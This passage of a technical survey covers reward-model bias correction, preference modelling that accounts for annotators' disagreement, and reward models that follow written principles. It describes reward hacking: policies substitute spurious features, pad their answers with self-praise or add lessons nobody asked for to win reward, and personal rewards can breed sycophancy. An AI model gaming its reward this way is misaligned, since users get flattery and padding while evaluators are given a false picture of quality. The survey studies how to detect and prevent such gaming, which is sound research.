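The GRPO run is a case of harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is taken as the measure of true quality. The paper also describes a problem it calls audit-distribution sensitivity, where the outcome depends on which responses were used to estimate the correction. This could happen with the newer reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues, which appear to underrate length when measured on the GSM8K pairs but to overrate it when measured by the correlation on RewardBench 2.

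Most reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The two-feature example needs only one addition to show why. Let accuracy be the true quality, and let the reward model score it correctly with a weight of 1. Accuracy has no correlation with confidence, but it may have one with length. The developer removes the weight of 1 on length, with β = 1, and deploys the same corrected reward model with four different starting policies:

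| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The correlations describe the starting policy's answers. The audit set contains other responses. Those responses, and the reward model's scores for them before and after the correction, are the same in all four rows, so any accuracy, win rate or correlation calculated from the set is also the same. A larger or more varied set doesn't help if it still leaves out the policy's answers.

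The second theorem shows that the developer can distinguish the outcomes if they also have the responses of both optimised policies, their true quality, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the change in quality and the feature averages define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies what to measure. A policy's win rate alone isn't enough to tell contaminated success from successful mitigation, since both raise quality.

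### What the theorems assume

The impossibility result shows that four such starting policies exist. It doesn't show how often real corrections fail, or that a benchmark score is useless as evidence. The proof assumes normal distributions and a linear score, and its outcomes are for the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective in single-turn conversations. A short training run may stop well before that optimum and show less movement than the formula predicts.

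The theorem has little bearing on an audit set drawn from the starting policy's own answers, because the cases it compares differ only in that policy. In the example, such a set would reveal both correlations. A developer who knew the true quality of the answers could then estimate the result of training, without doing the training, by weighting each answer by exp(r/β) within its prompt. This works only while the optimised policy stays close to the starting policy, because a sample contains few of the rare answers that strong optimisation makes common.

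Tests that use only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes no ranking but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the two-feature example, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the score over the starting policy's answers from 0.92 to 0.80, which slightly weakens optimisation. Some of the change after a correction may therefore come from the new scale. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale before and after the correction, or restoring the original scale.

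The positive result has stronger requirements. It requires knowing the true quality of the policies' responses, which in practice means using human judgement or questions with checkable answers. The rewards and features must be bounded, and no feature may duplicate a combination of the others. Each feature must also be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. This holds roughly for confidence, but less well for counts of headings or exclamation marks, because the length of the response limits them.

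The classification treats each feature as either spurious or relevant, but length is often partly both. If longer answers are somewhat better, length counts as relevant, and a shift towards it doesn't count as substitution. Averages can also hide a change, as when half the answers become overconfident and the other half underconfident, but average confidence stays the same. The check also can't rule out a shift towards a feature that isn't on the list.

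### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the required evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported all of it. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only when the team retested the methods. One of those two is the team's own length projection, which still improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 tested an optimised policy and found an improvement, but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's true quality changed. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

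The survey shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed in most of this work, including in the 12 successful cases. This doesn't mean that 30 corrections failed. The standard is new and demanding, and a policy that improves on a broad human comparison is a good result even if nobody has checked its confidence.

### Retesting after a correction

The developer needs answers to the same prompts from three policies: the starting policy, one optimised against the original reward, and one optimised against the corrected reward. The two optimised policies should use the same β and training settings. Without the second policy's answers, the developer cannot distinguish the effect of the correction from the effect of RLHF.

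Best-of-N is the version of this test that takes the least compute, because the same N responses can be scored with both the original and corrected rewards. With N = 64, the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 3.2, so the test can miss a replacement bias that appears later in reinforcement learning. If the correction passes, a short PPO or GRPO run should follow. Lamparth and colleagues advise testing at least two starting policies of different lineages, since the outcome can depend on the policy.

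They also advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. To track confidence, the developer can have the policy answer questions with known answers and state how sure it is, which also measures accuracy. With 1,000 questions per policy, a difference in accuracy of less than about 4.4 points could be due to chance. That is enough questions to detect the 15-point loss on TriviaQA, but a small loss would need more. Reading a sample of the answers may reveal features nobody thought to track.

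If quality falls and no other feature moves, the developer can repeat the test with the correction at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If quality improves at a lower strength, the original correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the feature was probably informative, and removing it was a mistake. If another feature moves, the developer can correct both together, but the new correction needs the same test on the optimised policy because a third feature may be correlated with the first two.

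## Modelling disagreement among annotators

To correct a bias, a developer must know which criterion is wrong. When annotators want different things, there may be no bias to remove. If half of them prefer the short battery answer and half prefer the detailed one, a scalar reward model gives both answers the same score, which helps neither group.

A developer's options for handling annotator disagreement depend on whether the data records who labelled each pair. Without that record, pooled pairs can show which responses people disagree about. With annotator identifiers, a model can learn the preferences of groups or individuals. A few labelled pairs from a new user may be enough to adapt the score to that user.

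### A spread of scores from pooled pairs

Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each response a distribution of scores, which is meant to show how the response's utility varies with the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the score as normally distributed. The chance that a beats b is then

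P(a beats b) = Φ( ( μ(a) − μ(b) ) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. P(a beats b) is then the chance that a random draw from a's distribution is higher than one from b's, with ties counting as half. Training minimises −log P(chosen beats rejected) in both versions.

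In the Borda count example, 60% of annotators chose a over b, 60% chose a over c, and everyone chose b over c. No single set of scores reproduces these figures, but the categorical version can reproduce them exactly, and in more than one way:

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1 with probability 60%, otherwise 0 | always 0.56 | always 0.44 |
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
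| Second fit | 1 with probability 60%, otherwise 0 | always 0.78 | always 0.67 |
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Both fits correctly identify response a as the one people disagree about. But a has the highest mean in the first fit and the lowest in the second, and the labels don't show which is right. If the mean-and-variance version fits the percentages, it always puts a first, because a normally distributed score that wins more than half the time must have the higher mean. That ranking comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. A developer can therefore trust DPL more to find contested responses than to rank them by average utility.

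To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the mean scores / ( variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response )

An r² of 1 means the responses account for all the variation in utility, and 1 − r² is the share the model attributes to hidden context. The team trained both versions on HH-RLHF, after GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data by the opposite objective.

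| Labels used for training | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions, although neither received the objective as an input. The value itself is harder to interpret, because 0.53 indicates mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other. The categorical version's training loss also includes a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which probably lowers its r². Developers should therefore compare datasets using the same version and settings rather than look for a universal threshold.

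**Risk-averse scoring.** Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to set the reward, by scoring each response at the 1% quantile of its distribution, a value that the utility should fall below only 1% of the time. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt may have a high mean because it is helpful, but it also has a wide spread because it does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. With this scoring, both versions of their model favoured harmful answers less often than an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, and the categorical version favoured them about half as often as the ordinary model. Accuracy on helpfulness hardly changed. When responses were scored by their means, both versions did slightly worse than the ordinary model on the jailbreak pairs, so the improvement came from using the low quantile rather than from fitting a distribution.

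A low quantile gives a small minority nearly a veto. In the three-response example, it ranks response a last in both fits, below response c, which every annotator ranks below b. This may be right when the minority objects to harm, but it is a poor rule for jokes, where a response that most users enjoy and a few dislike would score below one that nobody minds.

A wide spread can also reflect random error, because pooled labels are the same whether a stable 60% of annotators prefer response a or every annotator is unsure and chooses it 60% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, the developer can ask some annotators to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. Annotators with a firm preference will mostly repeat their choice, while unsure ones will often change it.

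### Several criteria in one reward model

A distribution for each response doesn't show which criteria conflict. In *PRISM* (unrelated to the PRISM dataset of conversations about values), Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to learn the criteria as well. Their reward model adds eight small output layers, called experts, to a frozen 3-billion-parameter model that already has GRM's regularised hidden states. Each expert outputs a mean and a standard deviation.

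Training has two stages. In the first, the experts learn from pooled pairs, and each one's estimate of the chance that the chosen response wins is approximately

σ( ( μ(chosen) − μ(rejected) ) / √( 1 + 0.39 · ( s(chosen)² + s(rejected)² ) ) )

An expert with a large standard deviation s learns less from pairs that contradict it. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the correction to the means has a strength of 0.88 when both standard deviations are zero, but only 0.36 when both are 2. An expert can therefore remain uncertain about pairs that fit another criterion and specialise in the rest. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed while a router learns how much weight to give each one for a given prompt. This stage uses a small set of pairs with labelled context, so pooled comparisons alone are not enough for the full method.

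The experts specialised without being assigned roles. One was most accurate on humour and storytelling, and another on rigour and factual accuracy. PRISM's average accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 79.1%, compared with 76.3% for a single Bradley-Terry output layer. On RPR, where preferences depend on a stated context, the figures were 83.2% and 65.9%. However, the single layer had no context labels, and MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that used them, scored only about one point below PRISM on each dataset.

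Zhou and colleagues also trained three policies against PRISM and, separately, against the single-layer reward. The policies' win rates peaked early and then collapsed with the single-layer reward, but remained stable with PRISM. All three policies had modestly higher final scores on ArenaHard v2.0 with PRISM. The smallest scored 3.75 rather than 2.3, and the best scored 20.2 rather than 19.1.

The paper claims that PRISM separates valid disagreement, which it represents with different experts, from uncertainty, which it represents with the experts' standard deviations. The evidence is mixed. The average standard deviation was 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark, as expected if it measures uncertainty. But the training loss also raises an expert's standard deviation when labels conflict, so the standard deviation can partly reflect disagreement. PRISM gives the same score to two users who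 send the same prompt, unless the prompt includes something about them.

### Learning from identified annotators

If the dataset records which labels came from the same person, a reward model can learn how people differ. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a short list of numbers z. An encoder reads some of the user's labelled pairs and outputs a distribution q over possible values of z. The reward model then scores a response using both the response and a z drawn from q. Training maximises

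average of log P(label given the pair and z) − KL( q(z given the user's labelled pairs) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices, and the second keeps q close to a fixed distribution p to prevent the encoder from overfitting to a few labels. The method, called variational preference learning (VPL), infers z from a new user's answers to between two and eight comparison questions, and doesn't need names or demographic details.

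To test VPL on text, Poddar and colleagues created artificial users from UltraFeedback's ratings. One user always chose the more helpful response and another the more honest one. With Llama 2 7B as the base model, VPL predicted 76.4% of their choices, compared with 47.2% for a Bradley-Terry model and 49.5% for DPL. With four kinds of user and the smaller GPT-2 as the base, VPL predicted 61.5% and the other two about 53%.

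The VPL team had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so the ordinary models had little chance of success. Real annotators agree much more often, and their preferences are less consistent. Movva and colleagues found that a personal weight on one feature helped only slightly in Community Alignment. VPL's results show that a few answers can identify a user with a clear, consistent criterion, but they don't show how much a typical user would gain.

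**Groups.** Learning preferences for groups takes less data per person. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a fixed number of reward models. They assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's labels, retrain each model on its annotators' labels, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They then train one policy for all groups by solving

maximise over π: minimum over groups u of ( average of r_u(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

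Here r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step, training improves the policy for whichever group has the lowest average reward.

The case for this approach starts with how badly one reward model can serve a minority. The team used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups and changed their proportions:

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
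| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a 2:1 ratio, the reward model already predicts the minority's preferences no better than chance. The paper also proves that, under some conditions, a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of the best policy for a given group. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and shrinks as its share of the labels rises. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but the comparison is with a policy trained for that group alone. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no shared policy can match the best policy for each, even if it is trained by max-min.

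In three simulated pairs of groups, the max-min policy beat the starting model in 55.6% to 60.0% of comparisons for the second group. Policies trained on a single reward with a 10:1 ratio did so in only 45% to 46%. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the groups from an evenly split population, so the single-reward policy with a 1:1 ratio is the fairer comparison. It won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons for the second group, 2 to 8 points below max-min. With only 50 test prompts, such differences could easily be due to chance. A harder test would be to identify a small minority among many annotators and then train a policy that serves it well.

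Clustering also finds the groups that differ most in their labels, which may not be the groups that matter. Two clusters might separate people who like prose from people who like bulleted lists, with the low-income students of the Pell Grant example spread across both. More clusters might help, but each would have less data. A developer worried about a particular conflict can collect pairs that test it and check whether the clusters predict different answers. VPL doesn't fix the number of groups, because z is continuous, but it too can learn only from differences that appear in the training comparisons.

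### Adapting to a new user from examples

VPL has to learn its encoder from users broadly like those it will serve. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) examines whether a transformer can adapt to a user whose preferences are quite different from those of its training users. The model receives some of the user's labelled pairs as input and predicts the next choice without retraining.

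In their theory, a user gives each feature of a response a fixed weight, and the score gap v between two responses is the weighted sum of their feature differences. A label is +1 if the user chooses the first response and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average label for a gap of v is tanh(v/2). The transformer they analyse multiplies each pair's feature differences by its label, averages the results, and applies a fixed matrix learned from other users.

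The tanh flattens strong preferences. A gap of 1.5 gives an average label of 0.64, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. Suppose a user has a weight of 4 on technical detail and 1.5 on warmth, and each example pair differs by one unit in only one of these features. In a new pair, the first response is one unit more detailed but two units less warm. The true gap is 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, so the user tends to prefer the first response. If the matrix treats both features alike, the transformer's estimate is proportional to 0.96 − 2 × 0.64 = −0.32, and it predicts the opposite. More examples make the averages more precise but don't correct this error. Sun and colleagues prove that this asymptotic bias occurs for some users and some distributions of features.

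Response times can remove the bias because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In the standard model that the paper adopts, evidence drifts towards one option at a rate of v, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary. The average time is tanh(v/2)/(2v), so

v = ½ · (average label) / (average response time)

For a gap of 4, the average time is 0.12, and ½ × 0.96/0.12 = 4. For a gap of 1.5, the average time is 0.21, and the same formula gives 1.5 after rounding. Dividing by the average time cancels the flattening, so a fixed matrix can now recover any user's weights.

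Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary labels alone "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers, but their proof covers only one simplified layer. That layer fails because its linear step is fixed. The labels contain enough information, because under the Bradley-Terry model the win rate p determines the reward gap exactly, as v = log(p/(1 − p)). Ordinary logistic regression on the new user's labels would therefore find the right weights, given enough varied examples.

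Their experiments still suggest that response times are useful in practice. On synthetic data, they trained GPT-2 on users from two populations and tested it on users from a third:

| Input | Familiar kinds of user | New kind of user |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from a held-out group, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. The features came from participants' own earlier ratings of the foods, so the model had much information about their tastes before it received any examples.

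The same benefit will be harder to get for chatbot responses. An annotator may choose slowly because the responses are long or because they took a break. The theory also requires averaging labels and times over many people with the same preferences who answer the same questions, which takes much more data than a few examples from one user. A developer could record annotators' response times now, since they cost little to store, but should compare them with a graded preference scale before relying on them.

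### When personal rewards work too well

A personal reward model may learn that a user likes to hear they are right. If the user chooses agreeable answers in the initial questions, the encoder can record this in z, and the policy will then agree with them more. This would look like a success if the model were judged by how accurately it predicts the user's choices. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that the risk is real, even though all users shared that reward.

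Personalisation can also narrow what a user sees. With a small β, even a moderate preference for short answers makes detailed ones almost disappear. The user then has no detailed answers to choose, so their later feedback can't show that their needs have changed.

The best reply to both objections is to limit what the personal score can change. A shared reward can score accuracy and harm for everyone, while the personal one scores only length, format and tone. The questions used to infer z should compare responses that are equally correct and differ only in those respects. Poddar and colleagues developed a way to choose the questions that reveal most about a user, and in simulated robot tasks it reached the same performance with half as many questions. A product could occasionally ask more of these questions, so that its estimate of a user's preferences isn't permanently fixed by their first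 few answers. These safeguards are plausible, but the accuracy tests reported for VPL would not show whether they work.

### Choosing a rule for one shared policy

Many developers will still train one policy for everyone, because separate policies are expensive or because the responses affect people other than the user. They then have to decide how to combine preferences. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users get a utility of 1 from an answer without the grant and 0 from one with it, while the other 20% get 0 and 10. Without a KL penalty, four reasonable rules lead to very different policies:

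| Rule | How often the assistant mentions the grant |
|---|---|
| Majority vote or Borda count | never |
| Highest mean utility | always |
| Max-min on the original utilities | 9% |
| Max-min with each group's utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 50% |

Max-min protects the group with the lowest average utility, which isn't necessarily the group with the most to gain. On the original utilities, it mentions the grant only 9% of the time, even though it seems designed to protect low-income students. At that rate, both groups already have an average utility of 0.9, and mentioning the grant more often would make the high-income group the worst off.

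Comparisons alone don't determine the scores that max-min needs, because each group's reward model has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. In the last row, adding 0.5 to all the low-income group's scores would halve the rate to 25%, even though no one's preferences had changed. Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy cancels the added constant, but the scale is still a choice. Poddar and colleagues replace a user's raw score for a response with its average chance of beating other responses, which puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. This also discards how much a user cares overall, as Borda counting does.

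A developer who has only pooled pairs cannot use some rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the percentages for each pair are enough for Borda count, majority vote, and Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by their majority wins minus their losses. The developer can train a model to predict these percentages and then apply the chosen rule. In the three-response example, Copeland's rule chooses a, which beats both others, while the Bradley-Terry fit chooses b.

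Counting first choices requires complete rankings, not just pooled pairwise comparisons. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pair is tied, and neither annotator puts a first. If the rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a, every pair would still be tied, but a would be one annotator's first choice. Among rules that award points by rank, only Borda count can be computed from pooled pairwise comparisons.

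No dataset can settle which rule is fair. Majority vote is easy to defend for a default format, because users can ask for something else and a wrong guess does little harm. But a few people lose a great deal if the assistant leaves out something like the Pell Grant, and preference pairs do not show how large that loss is, so the developer needs other evidence. The developer can at least compute the ranking under two or three rules before training. The choice of rule matters only where the rankings differ, and in those cases someone responsible for the product should look at the responses and decide, rather than accept whichever ranking the loss function produces.

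## Stating the criteria in words

Relabelling the data and retraining the reward model for every product would be slow. Some reward models instead take a third input, alongside the prompt and the response: a written principle that states which answers should score higher. For the battery question, the customer-service bot's principle could be "Briefly tell the user what to do", and the research assistant's could be "Explain the mechanism and give the evidence".

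Stating a criterion in words only works if the reward model has learned to use it. The model can't learn this from an ordinary preference dataset, because the pairs don't show how the label would change under a different criterion.

### SALMON

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, trained what they call an instructable reward model, a scalar model built on Llama whose input includes a few written principles. For the principle-based part of its training, a language model wrote two responses to each prompt and compared them under one principle at a time. The strength of its preference was the difference between the log-probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the better response, averaged over both orders of the responses.

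The team also wrote a negative version of every principle. Under the positive principle on concision, for example, a response should give the necessary information in few words, and under the negative one it should avoid answering directly. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a random selection of principles, some negative. The principle that gives the strongest preference between the two responses determines the label.

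Suppose the labelling model prefers the short battery answer by 2.0 under concision, and the detailed one by 0.8 under a principle about thoroughness. The short answer wins if the example includes both principles, but the detailed one wins if concision appears in its negative form. The same prompt and responses can therefore have opposite labels depending only on the principles, so a reward model that ignored the principles could do no better than chance on such examples.

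Sun and colleagues tested the model on pairs from HH-RLHF, giving it different principles each time. For the last column, they added a sentence to one response, evidently the worse one, saying that it was helpful, accurate and safe.

| Principles in the input | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary reward model) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
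| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| Harmlessness | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| Against known tricks, such as self-praise | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |

Switching the principles from helpfulness to harmlessness has the intended effect. The model's result falls by 13 points on the first set of pairs and rises by 7 on the second. But the ordinary reward model is within a point of the best result on both sets. So the principles let a developer choose between the two criteria, but they hardly make the model better at judging either one.

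With general principles, the model was misled by self-praise in more than 80% of pairs, far more often than the ordinary reward model was. The praise uses much the same words as the principles, so a model trained to look for "helpful" and "accurate" may have treated the claim as evidence. Adding a principle against commenting on one's own response raised accuracy to 89.8%. This fix took one sentence, whereas ordinary RLHF would have required new comparisons, although someone first had to notice the trick. The team found two other tricks in early training runs, where policies gave general advice instead of a solution and added lessons that nobody had asked for.

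Sun and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy called Dromedary-2 from Llama 2 70B, with three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by GPT-4, from 6.91 to 7.37. Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with over a million human comparisons, scored 6.88 on MT-Bench but did better than Dromedary-2 on AlpacaEval. The reward also included bonuses for length and for multilingual answers, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the principles. Yu and colleagues note that the team didn't release the reward model or its synthetic training data, which prevented others from testing it on unfamiliar principles.

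### Training RewardAnything

In June 2025, Yu and colleagues introduced RewardAnything-8B, a generative reward model based on Qwen3-8B and built solely to follow principles. It takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, writes a short analysis, scores each response from 1 to 5, and then ranks them.

The model reads the whole list of responses at once, so the score of one response can depend on the others, even though the notation S(principle, prompt, response) includes only one. This is not a problem for GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, but scores from separate lists may not be comparable.

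The team wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. The test principles are new to the model but come from the same people and the same five categories.

The training set has about 4,000 lists, labelled by language models with no human check. It is equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs, or about 43 per list, which implies roughly ten responses in each. For every list, the model writes 20 separate judgements. GRPO makes the judgements with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward for a judgement is

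reward = 0.15 · format + 0.85 · accuracy

The format part checks that the judgement contains some reasoning and that a program can read the output. It also checks that the output has all the required parts, scores the listed responses, and gives scores that match the ranking.

The accuracy part compares the judgement with the reference labels and penalises some errors more than others. Suppose the reference scores for A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1. Swapping A and B reverses a gap of 3, while swapping B and C reverses a gap of only 1, so the first mistake gets a larger penalty. An ordinary rank correlation would count them equally. The model also gets partial credit for scores close to the reference, for using the scale in a similar way, and for agreeing on the overall order and the top responses. Exact matches are rare, so partial credit lets the model learn from nearly every judgement.

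### How RABench decides which answer is right

To test their model, Yu and colleagues built RABench from RewardBench prompts and the 50 unused principles. For each combination of principle and prompt, ten language models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the responses.

An algorithm combines the four judges' rankings. For each ranking, it finds the longest sequence of responses whose order at least three judges support. The longest of these sequences becomes the core of the reference ranking.

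The published pseudocode is looser than this description. It checks only neighbouring responses in the sequence, so the order of the first and third may have the support of just two judges. It also counts a tie as support. Responses that don't fit into the sequence go to the bottom of the ranking, even if the judges merely disagreed about them. The reference scores come only from the judge whose ranking supplied the sequence.

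Human annotators provide some protection against the resulting errors. Two people examined each ranking independently, and the team kept only those that both accepted, which left 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 pairs. The annotators agreed on 89% of their decisions, with a Cohen's κ of 0.57. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

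With these figures, chance agreement must be about 74%, which is high because both annotators accepted most rankings. If they accepted equally many, each accepted about 85%, and the team discarded about a fifth of the rankings. That is a meaningful filter, but approving a ranking of eight or nine responses is easier than producing one, and an annotator might well have approved a somewhat different order too.

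### Results and what they measure

The table gives both accuracy on pairs and Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If a model ranks every response without ties, τ equals 2 × accuracy − 1, as in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy on RABench | Kendall's τ | τ expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scalar | 63.0% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
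| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scalar | 71.4% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, the untrained backbone | 71.3% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On RABench, RewardAnything matches GPT-4.1 and scores 10.6 points higher than its own backbone. But RABench scores models against a consensus of judges that includes GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, all of which are also tested on it. RewardAnything's training labels came from a similar consensus, so it learned to reproduce the kind of judgement that RABench tests. Its score shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can match this consensus about as closely as GPT-4.1, one of its members, does. The human check only partly establishes whether people applying the same principles would produce the same rankings.

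Better judgement probably accounts for only part of the 10.6-point improvement over the backbone, Qwen3-8B. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini order responses better than their accuracy implies. The most likely explanation is that some of their outputs were incomplete or unreadable, and that accuracy counted these as errors while τ left them out. Both models reason at length, and the team capped outputs at 2,048 tokens. Gemini also scored only 36.6% on RM-Bench's maths pairs, which is so far below guessing that it is hard to believe the score reflects its judgement. If this explanation is right, Qwen3-8B ordered about 76% of pairs correctly when it gave a usable answer, and roughly half of the improvement came from training it to finish in the required format.

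Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9% |
| No reward for format | 78.5% |
| Credit only for exact matches with the reference | 78.2% |
| No reasoning when judging | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised training instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

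Without any principle, the model scores 67.4%, so it gets more than half of its advantage over guessing from the prompt and the responses alone. This is because the ten language models used to build RABench differ greatly in ability and all tried to follow the principle, so a stronger model's response tends to be better under any principle. Unlike RMGAP, RABench doesn't reuse one set of responses with several criteria, so it doesn't directly test the central claim that one model can rank the same answers differently for different uses.

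Surprisingly, the supervised version did worse than the untrained backbone. Yu and colleagues think it memorised its training data. It may also have stopped reasoning, since the training labels contain scores and rankings but no reasoning to imitate. But supervised training on verdicts alone doesn't always hurt a judge. In *RM-R1*, a reasoning model described below, it raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 90.9%.

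RM-Bench provides better evidence because its labels don't depend on the four judges. Given a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation, RewardAnything scored 84.4% on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and 89.4% on the easy ones. This gap was much smaller than for Skywork's scalar model. But the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on hard comparisons and 76.4% on easy ones, so training had hardly any style bias to remove when the model was given the principle. Training did make it more accurate at every level of difficulty, particularly in maths and code.

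### Training a policy from a principle

In a case study of how a developer would use such a model, Yu and colleagues wrote a principle that a policy should firmly refuse harmful requests, refuse safe ones less often, and, when it must refuse, use a gentle tone and offer an alternative. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using RewardAnything as the only reward and no new preference labels. They trained a second policy the same way, but with Skywork's reward model.

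The policy trained with the principle refused slightly fewer safe requests on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. It still refused most unsafe requests, and more of its refusals offered alternatives. GPT-4.1 also clearly preferred its answers on MT-Bench, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4.1 presumably helped label RewardAnything's training data and might therefore favour the answers such a reward encourages.

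A more informative comparison would include the original Qwen3-8B with the same principle in its prompt. If a developer can state the criterion in words, they can give it to the policy directly and may not need to train anything. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this, but they find that a prompt alone often produces only partial compliance, so they also raise the probability of words that the principle makes more likely as the policy writes. Training against a reward seems most worthwhile when the principle is long, applies to every conversation, or concerns a quality that is easier to judge than to produce.

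A reward model that takes a principle as input can serve both the customer-service bot and the research assistant without retraining, but each product still needs its own trained policy unless the policy is also trained to take the principle as input.

### Reward models that write their own principles

Other generative reward models write their own criteria, so the developer doesn't have to supply them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM to write principles for each prompt, critique the responses against those principles, and score each response from 1 to 10.

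Asking a model to write principles before judging does little on its own. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on the hard chat pairs of RewardBench without principles and 75.9% with its own. Gemma 2 27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on those pairs but did not improve on a test of instruction following. Keeping only the principles that had led to the right verdict raised GPT-4o to 77.8% and Gemma to 68.0%. This filter uses the correct answers, so the result shows what well-chosen principles could achieve rather than what a developer would get on unlabelled data.

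To teach Gemma to write better principles, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on judgements that matched the labels in preference datasets. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the model gave its highest score to the response labelled best and −1 otherwise. The resulting model averaged 69.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles and 68.6% for a scalar model they trained from the same base. The scalar model did much better on questions with checkable answers (66.7% to 59.8%) but much worse on another benchmark, RMB.

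DeepSeek-GRM improves further if it judges the same responses repeatedly. Each attempt produces different principles, and the team adds up the scores. With 32 attempts, accuracy rose to 71.0%. It rose to 72.8% when a second reward model discarded the less reliable half of the attempts. Summing also makes ties less likely, because the total can take many more values than a single score from 1 to 10.

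*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to sort each prompt into one of two types. For a chat prompt, the model writes a list of weighted criteria. For a maths or coding prompt, it solves the problem itself before judging the answers. The team first trained it on about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models, then rewarded it for matching dataset labels.

| Version, starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RewardBench |
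|---|---|
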